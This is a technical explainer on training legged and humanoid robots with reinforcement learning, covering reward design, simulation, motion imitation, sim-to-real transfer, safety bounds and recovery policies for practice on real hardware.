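The curve is also nearly flat far from the target. A robot that stands still under a command of 2 m/s scores about one ten-millionth on this term, and shuffling forward at 0.2 m/s barely raises the score, so the algorithm gets almost no indication that moving forward is better. This is one reason to begin with slow commands and raise them as the policy improves. Nguyen Canh and colleagues did this for both speed and terrain difficulty. Engineers call such a schedule a *curriculum*.

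The energy term uses the square of the torque. Torque is proportional to current, and the heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so the term roughly tracks the power the motor wastes as heat, even when the robot is only holding a pose. The smoothness term penalizes shaking a joint back and forth many times a second, which damages gears on a real robot but causes no wear in simulation.

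The posture term shows how easily a reward can go wrong. $g_z$ is the vertical component of the gravity direction, measured in the trunk's frame. The formula works only if $g_z$ is +1 when the robot is upright. Robotics software often uses the opposite sign, in which case the term would give no reward for standing upright and the most reward for being upside down.

The reward usually has no term for falling, because the simulator just ends the run. In *BeyondMimic*, a run ends when the height or tilt of the torso strays too far from its target. Ending the run is a heavy penalty even with no points deducted, because the robot loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. A G1 that tracks its commands perfectly earns 2 per step from the first two terms, so with the discount factor of 0.99 used for this robot, a fall forfeits about $2/(1-0.99) = 200$ in future reward. However, if the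 penalties are so large that an ordinary step scores below zero, the best policy is to fall immediately to avoid losing more points.

No term concerns people near the robot, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any of the penalties.

### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

Nguyen Canh and colleagues trained the policy on 4,096 simulated G1s at once in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. A graphics card suits this work because the simulator does the same arithmetic for every robot, using different numbers. The simulator computed forces and movements 200 times per simulated second, and the policy chose new target angles at every fourth step, or 50 times per simulated second. The researchers also applied random pushes of up to 50 newtons, and they varied the robots' friction, mass and motor strength so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulated robots and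 a real one.

The network has three hidden layers, of 512, 256 and 128 units, and about 290,000 weights. It takes in about 235 numbers, most of which record the robot's last six actions, and outputs 29 target angles. Learning to walk took about 2,000 rounds of PPO, or 30 to 45 minutes on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The trained policy's typical speed error was 0.08 m/s, which makes the exponential in the speed term about 0.97. Training a dance-style gait on the same robot took about 40,000 rounds.

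NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* reports that a walking policy for Spot, with the same three layer sizes, trained at 85,000 to 95,000 frames a second on the same model of card. NVIDIA does not define a frame, but it is almost certainly one policy step of one robot. The run used 4,096 robots and took about four hours to complete 15,000 rounds. At 90,000 frames a second, that comes to 1.3 billion frames, or about 21 per robot in each round, which is close to the 24 or so policy steps that PPO commonly records. If a frame were a physics step, with four to each policy step, each robot would make only about five decisions per round.

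The post does not give the rate at which Spot's policy ran. If it was also 50 Hz, 90,000 policy steps would be 1,800 seconds of movement, so the card would simulate half an hour of walking every second. A day of training would give 1,800 days of walking, or about 4.9 years. Boston Dynamics' internal fleet of real Spots, at 2,000 hours a week, would need about five months to walk that long. The four-hour Spot run would have given about 300 days of experience, compared with nine days for ANYmal's walking policy in the same computing time in 2019.

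The simulation is fast only because it runs many robots at once. Each simulated Spot takes about 22 policy steps per second of computing, so it moves at less than half real speed.

PPO needs this much data partly because it discards each batch after a few passes. It took 300 days of practice to produce a policy for walking on flat ground, which a foal can do within hours of birth. Other researchers have cut training time further. *‘공 던지기’ 영상만 보고 휴머노이드 학습시켰다…AI로 로봇 훈련에 시간·비용 단축* (곽, 2026), an article in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, mentions a method published by a Berkeley team in 2025 that trains a humanoid to walk in about 15 minutes. At that speed, engineers can try a new set of reward weights and discard it within a morning.

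### Copying recorded human motion

A reward for walking at 1 m/s is easy to write, but a reward for a cartwheel is harder. The robot has to put its hands and feet down in the right order and pass through an upside-down position that most rewards would penalize as a fall. A policy trained from scratch to do such a movement tends to learn something violent or strange that happens to score well.

*Motion imitation* avoids the problem by rewarding the robot for following a recording. The idea came from computer animation, where a system called DeepMimic used it to teach simulated characters. Engineers first convert the human's movement into joint angles for a robot with different proportions. They then reward the policy at each step for being close to the recording at that moment. Liao and colleagues use

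$$r = \sum_{\chi \in \{p,\,R,\,v,\,w\}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar{e}_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right) \;-\; \lambda_l r_{\text{limit}} \;-\; \lambda_s r_{\text{smooth}} \;-\; \lambda_c r_{\text{contact}}.$$

The four exponentials have the same shape as the G1's speed term. They measure errors in position ($p$), orientation ($R$), speed ($v$) and turning rate ($w$), each squared and averaged over selected parts of the body. $\sigma_\chi$ sets how large an error the reward tolerates. The three penalties discourage joint positions near their limits, sudden changes in the commands, and collisions between parts of the robot's body. The formula has no term specific to cartwheels, yet the same reward and settings trained sprints, jumping spins and cartwheels that worked on a real humanoid. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), a system for athletic motion learned from video, reuses the reward.

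The fullest demonstration is *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the two organisations that develop Atlas's learned movements. *ZEST* trained policies for Atlas, the G1 and Spot from motion capture, single-camera video and hand-made animation. Motion capture is accurate. Movements extracted from video jitter, and the feet appear to skate. Animation looks clean but is often physically impossible. The same training method had to work with all three.

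At each step, the policy receives the next frame of the recording, the robot's current body-sensor readings and its own previous action. It learns to output a correction to the recorded joint angles. If the corrections were always zero, the robot would play back the recording and fall, because the recording doesn't account for the robot's weight or motors.

Two additions to the training made difficult movements possible. First, the researchers divided each recording into short segments, kept a running failure score for each, and started more practice runs in the segments with high scores. A robot that always starts at the beginning of a long routine rarely reaches the hard part near the end, and one that starts at random points spends most of its time on easy parts. Liao and colleagues use the same method with one-second segments, and also give extra practice to the seconds just before a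 failure, where the mistake usually happened. Second, the simulator applies an artificial force and torque to support the robot's trunk early in training. This support is stronger in segments where the robot fails more, and it fades to nothing as the robot improves.

Each policy trained for about 10 hours, or 7,000 rounds, on one data-centre graphics card, and then ran on the robot without further training. Atlas copied a forward roll, a cartwheel, an army crawl and a short breakdance from motion capture. The G1 climbed onto and off a box using movements taken from video, and Spot did continuous backflips based on an animation. Sleiman and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently over repeated trials.

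The crawl and the breakdance are the most telling results because model-based controllers usually need to know in advance which parts of the body will touch the ground, and engineers avoid movements in which the forearms, back and torso all touch it. In the breakdance, one leg also passes under the other and unavoidably rubs against it. Imitation improved ordinary walking too. Atlas rolled from heel to toe, nearly straightened its knees and stepped quietly, which engineers find very hard to achieve by adding reward terms.

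These performances are weaker evidence of a robot's judgement than they seem. Each skill shown on hardware had its own policy, trained only on that skill. The researchers also trained one network on many skills but used it only in simulation, because specialised policies tracked movements better for the same training time. The policies received no camera images, so a G1 climbing a box relies on the box being in the same place as in the recording. To go beyond fixed routines, Liao and colleagues trained a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the behaviour of their tracking policies. At run time, an operator can steer the model by giving it a simple quantity to reduce, such as the distance to a waypoint or a penalty for being close to an obstacle, and it combines pieces of the learned movements to do so without retraining.

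### Rewards and simulators written by language models

Language models can write reward functions, since a reward is a few lines of code. In 2023 researchers at NVIDIA and several universities built Eureka, which gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a task description and asked for several candidate reward functions. Eureka trained a policy with each candidate, gave GPT-4 statistics on how each term of the reward had changed during training, and asked for better versions. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Instead of setting a reward for each behaviour, engineers had to define the measure of success that Eureka used to compare candidates, and a careless definition is as easy to exploit as a careless reward.

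Building the simulator used to take longer than writing the reward, because someone had to model the robot's surroundings by hand and estimate masses, hinges and friction. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, October 2026) showed a Google model building simulations from robot camera feeds, video filmed by a person at work, and sketches on paper. In one demonstration, the model controls a Spot with an arm and must drop drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. It writes a simulated copy of the bin, with a working pedal and lid, and practises balancing on three legs in the simulation before the robot steps on the real pedal.

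Google DeepMind used the same model in a pipeline from video to simulation to robot, and tested the pipeline on the throwing game cornhole. *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲* (何, 2026) describes four steps. First, the model tracked the arm swing in a video of a person throwing a beanbag and mapped it onto the joints and hand of Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik. Second, it used the robot's cameras to locate the board and built a physics simulation of the robot and the board. Third, it simulated throws and adjusted the posture and swing until the arm moved in a smooth arc. Finally, it observed each throw by the real robot and shifted the release point by a few centimetres. The robot put seven bags in a row through the hole. The process took hours, whereas building the simulation by hand had taken weeks.

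Seven successful throws are weak evidence of reliability, because a thrower that hits 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of such a streak. The practice may also not have been reinforcement learning of the kind PPO performs. 何 and 곽 describe a model that looks at a throw, works out what went wrong and changes the next one. Adjusting a handful of numbers could be enough for one swing at a fixed target, whereas a walking policy needs hundreds of thousands of weights. The demonstration does show that a general-purpose model can build a simulation accurate enough for a robot to practise in, leaving an error of a few centimetres to correct on the hardware.

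The last step depended on missed throws being harmless. If the model underestimates the stiffness of a pedal's spring, Spot will practise a push that is too light, but it can try again. A heavy humanoid that has practised on simulated stairs of the wrong height may fall down real stairs before anyone notices the error.

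## Moving a policy from simulation to a real robot

Most simulator errors are harder to find than a wrong staircase height, which anyone can measure and correct. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes the simulation-to-reality gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical process that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. Training can make a small error matter more, because PPO reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator. If the simulated feet grip a little too firmly, the best-scoring gait may depend on the extra grip.

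### Where the simulator and the robot differ

| Source of error | What a simple simulator assumes | What happens on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid feet on a hard, even floor | Feet slip, bounce or land late, and the trunk twists |
| Motor behaviour | Motors deliver the requested torque at once | Joints lag, sag under load or run out of torque at speed |
| Delay | Every command uses fresh readings | Corrections come late, and the robot sways or shakes |
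| Sensor noise | Exact angles and speeds | The policy reacts to movements that did not happen, and joints tremble |
| Wear | The robot never changes | Loose gears and smooth soles gradually spoil a gait that used to work |

Contact is hard to simulate because a foot's impact lasts only milliseconds. The simulator used to train the G1 to walk computed forces only once every five milliseconds. Simulators therefore use simplified contact rules, which differ from one simulator to another. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) compares the behaviour of a four-legged robot with an arm in two popular simulators. In Isaac Gym the robot's heading swung from side to side, and in MuJoCo its feet drifted across the floor. Raising one contact setting in MuJoCo almost stopped the drift, but only by making the feet resist sliding far more than real feet do.

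Motors cause trouble of their own. *AGILE* (2026), a training workflow tried on two humanoids, lists motor modelling and contact as main causes of failure during development, along with policies that demanded movements the real motors could not follow. In the simplest model of an electric motor, the available torque falls in a straight line with speed:

$$\tau_{\text{available}} = \tau_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

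Here $\omega$ is the joint's speed and $\omega_0$ is the speed at which its available torque falls to zero. A knee with a maximum torque of 90 N·m can deliver 45 N·m at half of $\omega_0$. If the simulator allows 90 N·m at every speed, the policy can learn a jump that needs twice the torque the real knee can deliver at that speed.

The gap between simulation and reality can leave a robot upright but unsteady. In a webinar for the robot maker Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin describes "Drunken Robot Syndrome", in which a humanoid stays up by taking many small, hesitant steps. He links it to the heavy penalty for falling, which teaches the policy to put staying upright above everything else.

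### Measuring the robot and its motors

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers weigh the robot's parts, then command a joint to follow a known motion, such as a swing that gradually speeds up, and record where the joint actually goes. They replay the same commands in the simulator and search for the settings that bring the two recordings closest together:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left(q_t^{\text{real}} - q_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)\right)^2$$

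The list $\xi$ holds simulator settings such as friction, damping and delay, and $q_t$ is the joint angle at time $t$. Engineers call the search for the best values of these settings *system identification*. The search cannot add a setting that the simulator lacks. If the real gears have play and the simulated ones have none, it will compensate with the wrong amount of friction.

With a *learned motor model*, engineers don't need a separate simulator setting for every effect. They record a real motor running, then train a small network to predict its torque from recent joint speeds and recent gaps between the target and actual joint angles. The simulator uses this network in place of a motor formula. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal, whose springs are hard to describe with equations, using less than four minutes of recorded leg movement. The model is only reliable for the speeds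 and loads in the recording, and making the recording requires a controller that can already move the robot.

Policies trained with soft joints depend more on accurate motors. Morgenstein recommends soft joints for training and chooses the stiffness $K_p$ so that a target at the far end of the joint's range produces exactly the maximum torque. For a 90 N·m knee that bends through 3 rad, that gives a $K_p$ of 30. If the same knee were five times as stiff, a target only 0.6 rad away would already produce full torque, so the random actions early in training would often push the joint as hard as possible in one direction or the other. Soft joints make these actions gentler, but the robot must then deliver the requested torque accurately. Spot can do this because it measures torque at the joint, unlike many cheaper robots.

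### Domain randomisation

However carefully engineers measure one robot, the next one off the production line will differ, and so will the floor. *Domain randomisation* trains the policy across many simulators instead of one. At the start of a run, the software draws each uncertain setting at random from a range, and training maximises the average return over all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

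$J_{\xi}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in a simulator with settings $\xi$, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the software draws those settings. The real robot doesn't have to match any one of these simulators, as long as the policy can control a robot like it.

Nguyen Canh and colleagues varied three properties of the G1 in this way:

| Property | Range | What the range means |
|---|---|---|
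| Friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.25 | A planted foot holds against a sideways force of 0.5 to 1.25 times the load on it |
| Mass of the main body | ±15% | Even 15% of the whole 35 kg robot would be only about 5 kg |
| Motor strength | ±10% | A 90 N·m knee delivers between 81 and 99 N·m |

Making a policy more robust reduces its performance. For example, friction limits a robot's acceleration along level ground to about $\mu_f g$, where $\mu_f$ is the friction coefficient. This limit is 12.3 m/s² at a coefficient of 1.25 and 4.9 m/s² at 0.5. If the coefficient can be anywhere in that range, a policy that cannot detect it has to stay under 4.9 m/s² to avoid slipping, even on floors that would allow more than twice as much. Extending the range down to 0.2 would lower the limit to 2.0 m/s² on every floor.

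In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of performance in an extreme case. They randomised the robot's whole body, including its proportions and the number of working joints, and trained one policy that ran on seven different real humanoids without further training. Across twelve simulated humanoids, it reached about 85% of the performance of policies trained for each robot. They also had to prevent the randomisation from producing physically impossible bodies, which can make the simulation unstable. For example, drawing a solid object's moments of inertia about its three axes independently could give 1, 1 and 3, but none can exceed the sum of the other two.

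Averaging also has a weakness, because a policy can get a high average return while failing on rare combinations of properties. If the software draws the G1's friction, mass and motor strength independently and uniformly from their ranges, only about one simulated robot in a thousand will be in the lowest tenth for all three. That is about four of the 4,096 training together, so a policy that makes those robots fall every time loses very little average return.

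Randomisation is still the standard method. Scheuch's 2025 survey of more than 250 papers, *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Locomotion Tasks on Legged Robots*, found it in over 80 systems, usually alongside other methods. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), reports that walking policies trained with randomisation and learned motor models now routinely work on real robots without further training. Tasks that depend on touch, soft materials or vision typically still need some real-world data.

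### A teacher that sees the hidden variables

A policy could avoid many of the drawbacks of randomisation if its inputs included how slippery the floor was. The simulator has the exact value, but the robot has no friction sensor. *Teacher and student training* works around this in two stages.

Engineers first train a teacher with reinforcement learning and give it the hidden variables, such as friction, added mass and the exact shape of the ground. The teacher can use long strides on a rough floor and short ones on a smooth floor. They then train a student that receives only what the real sensors supply, usually over a short history, to produce the same commands:

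$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \pi_{\phi}(o_{t-h},\dots,o_t) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s_t) \right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the student's weights, $o_{t-h},\dots,o_t$ are its last few observations, and $s_t$ is the full state given to the teacher. During this stage, the student usually controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the target output at each step. If the teacher controlled the robot, the student would train only on situations that a skilled walker gets into and would not learn to correct its own mistakes.

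The student can infer some of what it cannot measure from the history. If a leg sweeps back faster than its torque should allow, the foot is probably slipping. But the student can detect a slip only after it has started, which may be too late on a staircase.

Researchers disagree about how much history a policy needs. Scheuch includes history in his recommended method. Morgenstein argues that a single time step is enough for a well-measured robot, and that extra inputs are generally an excuse for poor measurement. He would rather train a separate network to estimate the robot's speed. His argument is convincing for properties of the robot that engineers can measure in a laboratory, but those measurements cannot predict what floor the robot will meet next. He also uses teacher and student training for a different purpose, to copy a policy learned with soft joints into one that works with the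 stiff joints some hardware needs.

### Atlas on wheels

In November 2026 Boston Dynamics showed a wheeled version of Atlas designed to push its motors into conditions that simulators model inaccurately. In *Atlas is on a roll*, Nam quotes Andy Wu, an engineer on the project, who wanted to see "how faithfully a learned whole-body controller can work with real actuators" near their limits. A motor holding up a standing leg needs high torque at low speed. The wheeled robot's motors need high torque and high speed at the same time, because they have to carry its weight while it accelerates, turns and brakes.

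The hardware change was small. Boston Dynamics' engineers used adapters to attach electric-scooter wheels to Atlas's existing ankle motors, according to *Boston Dynamics поставила робота Atlas на колёса* (2026). Dir.bg's *Boston Dynamics постави хуманоидния Atlas на колела за екстремни тестове* explains that the simulator treated each wheel as an ankle that could turn without limit. Simulated motors did not always behave like real ones, so the engineers tested the real motors and corrected their models.

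The policies trained this way let the real robot drive, steer, move sideways and balance on one wheel. Atlas also landed a jump with a 360° spin on its first attempt, following a recording of a person. Wu had looked for recordings of people sliding their feet, and in the sideways dashes the policy learned to steer the wheels and roll where a person would slide.

The spin is good evidence that the corrected motor models were accurate enough for one demanding movement, but weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that lands only half of its jumps still has a 50% chance of landing the first. Published accounts don't give a failure rate or compare simulated and real torque. Dir.bg reports that Boston Dynamics already uses the results to improve the legged Atlas, and that the team next wants the policy to stay stable when a motor fails.

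### How large the gap is on hardware

*BFM-Zero* (2025) compares a humanoid's performance on six recorded movements in simulation and on the real robot. Its average joint-angle error, apparently summed over all joints, was 0.80 rad in a randomised simulator and 1.14 rad on the real robot, about 40% higher. The increase was 8% for one dance and 63% for fast walking. The researchers call the gap acceptable because it comes to only 0.0117 rad (0.7°) per joint.

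In the same comparison, the error in a simulator without randomisation was 0.78 rad. Randomisation added about 0.03 rad, and moving to the real robot added more than ten times as much. The real robot started from a random pose, which explains part of the difference. Even so, the randomised simulator was a poor guide to how much the error would grow on the real robot.

Averages can also hide the most dangerous moments. *DeepInsight II* (2026) compares two versions of a humanoid controller on 25 movements that had qualified in simulation, with three hardware trials of each. One version's position errors were 19% larger on the robot than in simulation. Its jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) was 36% higher at the 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of readings exceed. For the other version, the increases were 11% and 17%. Yet both versions had lower average jerk (measured as a root mean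 square) on the robot, so an engineer who looked only at that average would conclude that the robot moved more smoothly than in simulation.

### What a safety guarantee has to assume

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomisation as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its method penalises states in which the randomised simulators predict different outcomes, because the predictions are least trustworthy there. The paper proves that the resulting policy satisfies its safety constraint if the difference between the simulators and reality stays within a bound. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits constraint violations during training with high probability, and its policies ran on a real G1 and a small drone. That limit applies to the training process, so it does not establish how the policies behave when the physics changes.

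A 2026 result covers policies that adapt to the real system. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the policy uses real data to estimate the hidden properties of the system it controls. The expected cost, a score for unsafe behaviour, then satisfies

$$J_c \le d + L_c\,\epsilon(N_{\text{real}}).$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit used in training, $\epsilon(N_{\text{real}})$ is the expected error in the estimate after $N_{\text{real}}$ real samples, and $L_c$ is the most that cost can change per unit of error. If $d$ is 0.01, $L_c$ is 0.5 and the error is 0.1, the bound is 0.06, which is six times the limit, though more real data would bring it closer to $d$.

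The proof assumes that cost changes smoothly with the system's properties, that the policy is safe in every training environment, and that the real system lies within the range those environments cover. On a legged robot, a small loss of friction can turn a secure step into a slip, which makes $L_c$ large and the bound weak. When a robot leaves the laboratory, the real system may not lie within the training range.

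Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid having to trust the simulator. Their method, Dejavu, needs a safe policy already running on the real system, and it uses that policy's recordings to test a replacement before the replacement controls anything. Both policies assign a probability to each action, so software can calculate how much more or less likely the new policy was to produce a recorded sequence of actions:

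$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Suppose the robot once pushed too hard with a knee under the old policy and nearly fell. If the new policy is twice as likely to produce the actions that led to the near-fall, the cost of the near-fall is doubled. The weighted costs in each recording are added up, and the average of these totals is an estimate of the new policy's expected cost. Dejavu computes an upper bound on that expected cost, adds an allowance for costs after the recordings end, and approves the new policy only if the total is within the safety limit.

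Each test has a small chance of approving an unsafe policy, and over many updates these chances add up. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed lifetime allowance for such errors between the tests. In the simplest version, test $k$, counting from zero, gets a share of $1/((k+1)(k+2))$. With an allowance of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.8% and 0.4%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many updates follow. A poor simulator increases the amount of real data a test needs but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

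The assumptions that costs have a maximum and that the starting policy is safe are manageable for a legged robot. The others are harder to meet.

- **The weights need a known cap.** At 50 decisions a second, a ratio of just 1.02 at every step multiplies to about 20,000 in ten seconds. Dejavu cuts off weights above the cap, which can make the new policy look safer than it is. Tangri and Calliess provide a check for this, because the average weight falls below 1 when the cut-off matters.
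- **The old policy must sometimes act as the new one would.** Engineers usually switch off the random variation in a policy's commands after training. The recordings then contain none of the new policy's different actions, so operators would have to leave some randomness on in a robot that is trying to balance.
- **The new policy must not learn from the test recordings.** Boston Dynamics' engineers recreate logged falls in simulation, so they would need separate logs for the test.
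- **The real environment must stay the same.** Recordings from a new robot on dry floors do not describe a worn one on wet floors.

A policy also counts as safe if its average penalty for unsafe behavior is low enough, so a "safe" policy could still have a rare, severe fall. Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on simulated benchmarks. The method currently looks better suited to software that makes one decision a second, such as choosing a walking speed, because the same ratio of 1.02 per decision compounds to only 1.22 over ten seconds.

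### Variation that nobody included

A policy can still perform its task after transfer but with a smaller safety margin. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a drone's policy in a more detailed simulator than the one it was trained in. The score for how well it tracked the commanded velocity differed by only 13%, but the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. The researchers suggest training with enlarged obstacles to compensate for the difference. The real drone then repeated ten of the 100 test flights without touching an obstacle, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

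*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about robot arms, which may place an object accurately but exceed a force limit on the way. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing robots against changes that nobody calibrated for, because success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee success under other conditions.

Randomisation prepares a policy only for the variation its designers included. Nguyen Canh and colleagues' factory-patrol G1 robot has planning software with a tool for assessing spills, and the simulated factory used to test it contains pipes full of hot oil. But its walking policy was trained only on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, and the coefficient on oily steel can be 0.2 or lower.

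## Robots that keep learning on real hardware

A robot that practises on an oily steel floor learns from that floor's real friction. It also learns with its own worn gears and slow motors, so errors in how a simulator models these conditions no longer matter.

Learning on real hardware is slow and can cause damage or injury. One robot running at 50 Hz produces 180,000 policy steps in an hour, about as many as the graphics card that trained Spot's walking policy simulated in two seconds. The robot also has to explore by trying actions that may be worse than the ones it would normally take, and a bad action can break a gear or make a 35 kg robot fall on someone.

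### What practice on hardware requires

When a simulated robot falls, software instantly returns it to its starting position, but a real robot must get back by itself or someone must carry it. If the task is folding laundry, someone also has to crumple the shirt again before the next attempt.

The training software also needs a signal of whether each attempt succeeded. Often a person watches and labels the attempt, but a model can do this too. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a *vision-language-action model*, a large model that takes camera images and instructions in words and produces robot movements. This one also estimates the robot's progress, and the estimate serves as the reward. Success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. However, errors in the estimate become errors in the reward,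 so if the model scores a nearly closed lid as closed, the robot will learn to stop before the lid is shut.

Human corrections speed up learning. An operator takes over when the robot is about to make a mistake, and the software records what the operator does. People move consistently in some directions and vary in others, so *BEE* (2026) estimates which directions are consistent and keeps the policy close to the person's movements only in those. It averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of practice data. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned corrections into language commands and reached 100% success on three tasks within 101 minutes of practice. Over twelve operations in a row, its success rate was 50%. If that means half the attempts completed all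 twelve, each operation worked about 94% of the time.

When a legged robot begins to fall, another controller has to take over, because the robot's lean can almost triple in 0.3 seconds, too fast for an operator to correct. An operator does have time to correct a robot arm that is about to miss a socket.

### Google's recovery policy

In 2022 researchers at Google tested a pair of policies on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg. A learner policy practised the task, and a recovery policy brought the robot back to a stable stance (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*). *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) compares the recovery policy to the training wheels on a child's bicycle.

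The recovery policy took over if the trunk was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m, tilted by more than about 15°, moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolled faster than 0.5 rad/s. The researchers chose these thresholds so that the robot could still recover after crossing one.

If the recovery policy returns control to the learner too early, the two policies alternate rapidly. To avoid this in simulation, the software used a simplified physics model to predict the next 0.16 seconds under the learner, and handed control back only if the robot would stay within the thresholds. This took too much computing on the real robot, so the recovery policy ran for one second each time instead. The hardware results therefore support using a separate recovery policy but do not test the predictive handover.

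| Task | Practice time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the normal trot |
| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Left and right feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four jumps in a row, compared with two before practice |

Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time. The times in the table add up to less, probably because they exclude automatic resets and battery changes. The robot walked back to its starting position by itself after each attempt.

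On the efficient-walking task, the recovery policy's share of the time fell from 20% to almost zero. On the balancing task it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so even at the end the learner controlled the robot for about a third of the time. The low number of falls on that task is largely due to the recovery policy, and the learner alone might have fallen much more often.

In simulations of the narrow-footed walk, checking 0.32 seconds ahead rather than not at all cut falls from 551 to 204 with little loss of reward, although the recovery policy took over almost twice as often. But halving the two speed thresholds cut the reward by more than half, because the learner had less freedom to practise.

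### Limiting how much the policy can change

Another way to reduce falls is to begin with a policy that already walks and restrict how training can alter it. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, did this with policies for the Unitree Go2. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$. The researchers froze these weights and added a small correction:

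$$h = W_0\,x + B A\,x$$

Here $h$ is the layer's output before the next processing step, $A$ is a single row of numbers and $B$ is a single column. In a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ has 131,072 weights, while $A$ and $B$ have 768 in total. The correction can shift the layer's output along only one line, by an amount that depends on the input. $B$ starts at zero, so practice begins with exactly the policy from the simulator. Engineers call this method *low-rank adaptation* and often use it to adjust language models.

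SLowRL also has a recovery policy, which takes over when the robot tilts too far. To see what each part contributes, the researchers compared it with ordinary training of all the weights, with and without the recovery policy. The average number of failures during training was:

| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
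| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

SLowRL cut tuning time by 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping, an average of 46.5%. Those savings come from tests that moved policies between two simulators with different physics. The failure counts probably do too, since the detailed hardware results cover only jumping. On the real Go2, an hour of practice with SLowRL raised the jump's reward from −19 to −7, while the reward stalled near −15 when all the weights were trained with the recovery policy.

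The critic, which predicts future reward, also needed retraining. When the researchers left it frozen, its prediction error was almost 30 times as large and the policy did not learn a good gait. The critic's predictions were based on the simulator's physics, so it gave wrong estimates of which real actions were better than expected.

These results are promising for correcting a policy on one known robot. But the tests took place on flat ground, a motion-capture system measured the robot's position and speed, and people had to define the safe region by hand. Limiting the correction to one line doesn't limit its size, so a low-rank change can still be dangerous.

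### When the recovery policy distorts learning

PPO assumes that the policy being trained chose the recorded actions, which isn't true when a recovery policy takes over. Suppose the learner proposes a lunge, the recovery policy makes the robot step back instead, and the robot stays upright. Yang and colleagues recorded the learner's proposed action, with a penalty for using the recovery policy. The lunge is then recorded with an outcome it didn't cause, and training can make lunges more likely.

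Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this. The probability of a run is a product of terms for the physics and the actions, and its logarithm is a sum. The learner's weights $\theta$ affect only the terms for actions that the learner chose, so all the other terms disappear when one works out how to change $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{learner}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

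$J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return when both policies share control, $R(\tau)$ is the return of one run, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights. The sum leaves out the steps that the recovery policy controlled, but the return still includes their consequences. If the learner tips the robot too far and the recovery fails, the failure counts against the learner's earlier actions.

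SafeExplorer also trains the learner to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each:

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
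| Ant, a simple four-legged robot | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column shows how many falls were needed to train the recovery policy. Training it in a simulator makes those falls harmless but gives the policy its own simulation-to-reality gap. Even 830 falls would be far too many on hardware. If the Go1 chose actions 50 times a second, its 16 million practice steps would take 89 hours, with a fall about every six minutes. Daneshmand and colleagues present SafeExplorer as a correction to PPO and do not claim that it makes training from scratch practical on hardware.

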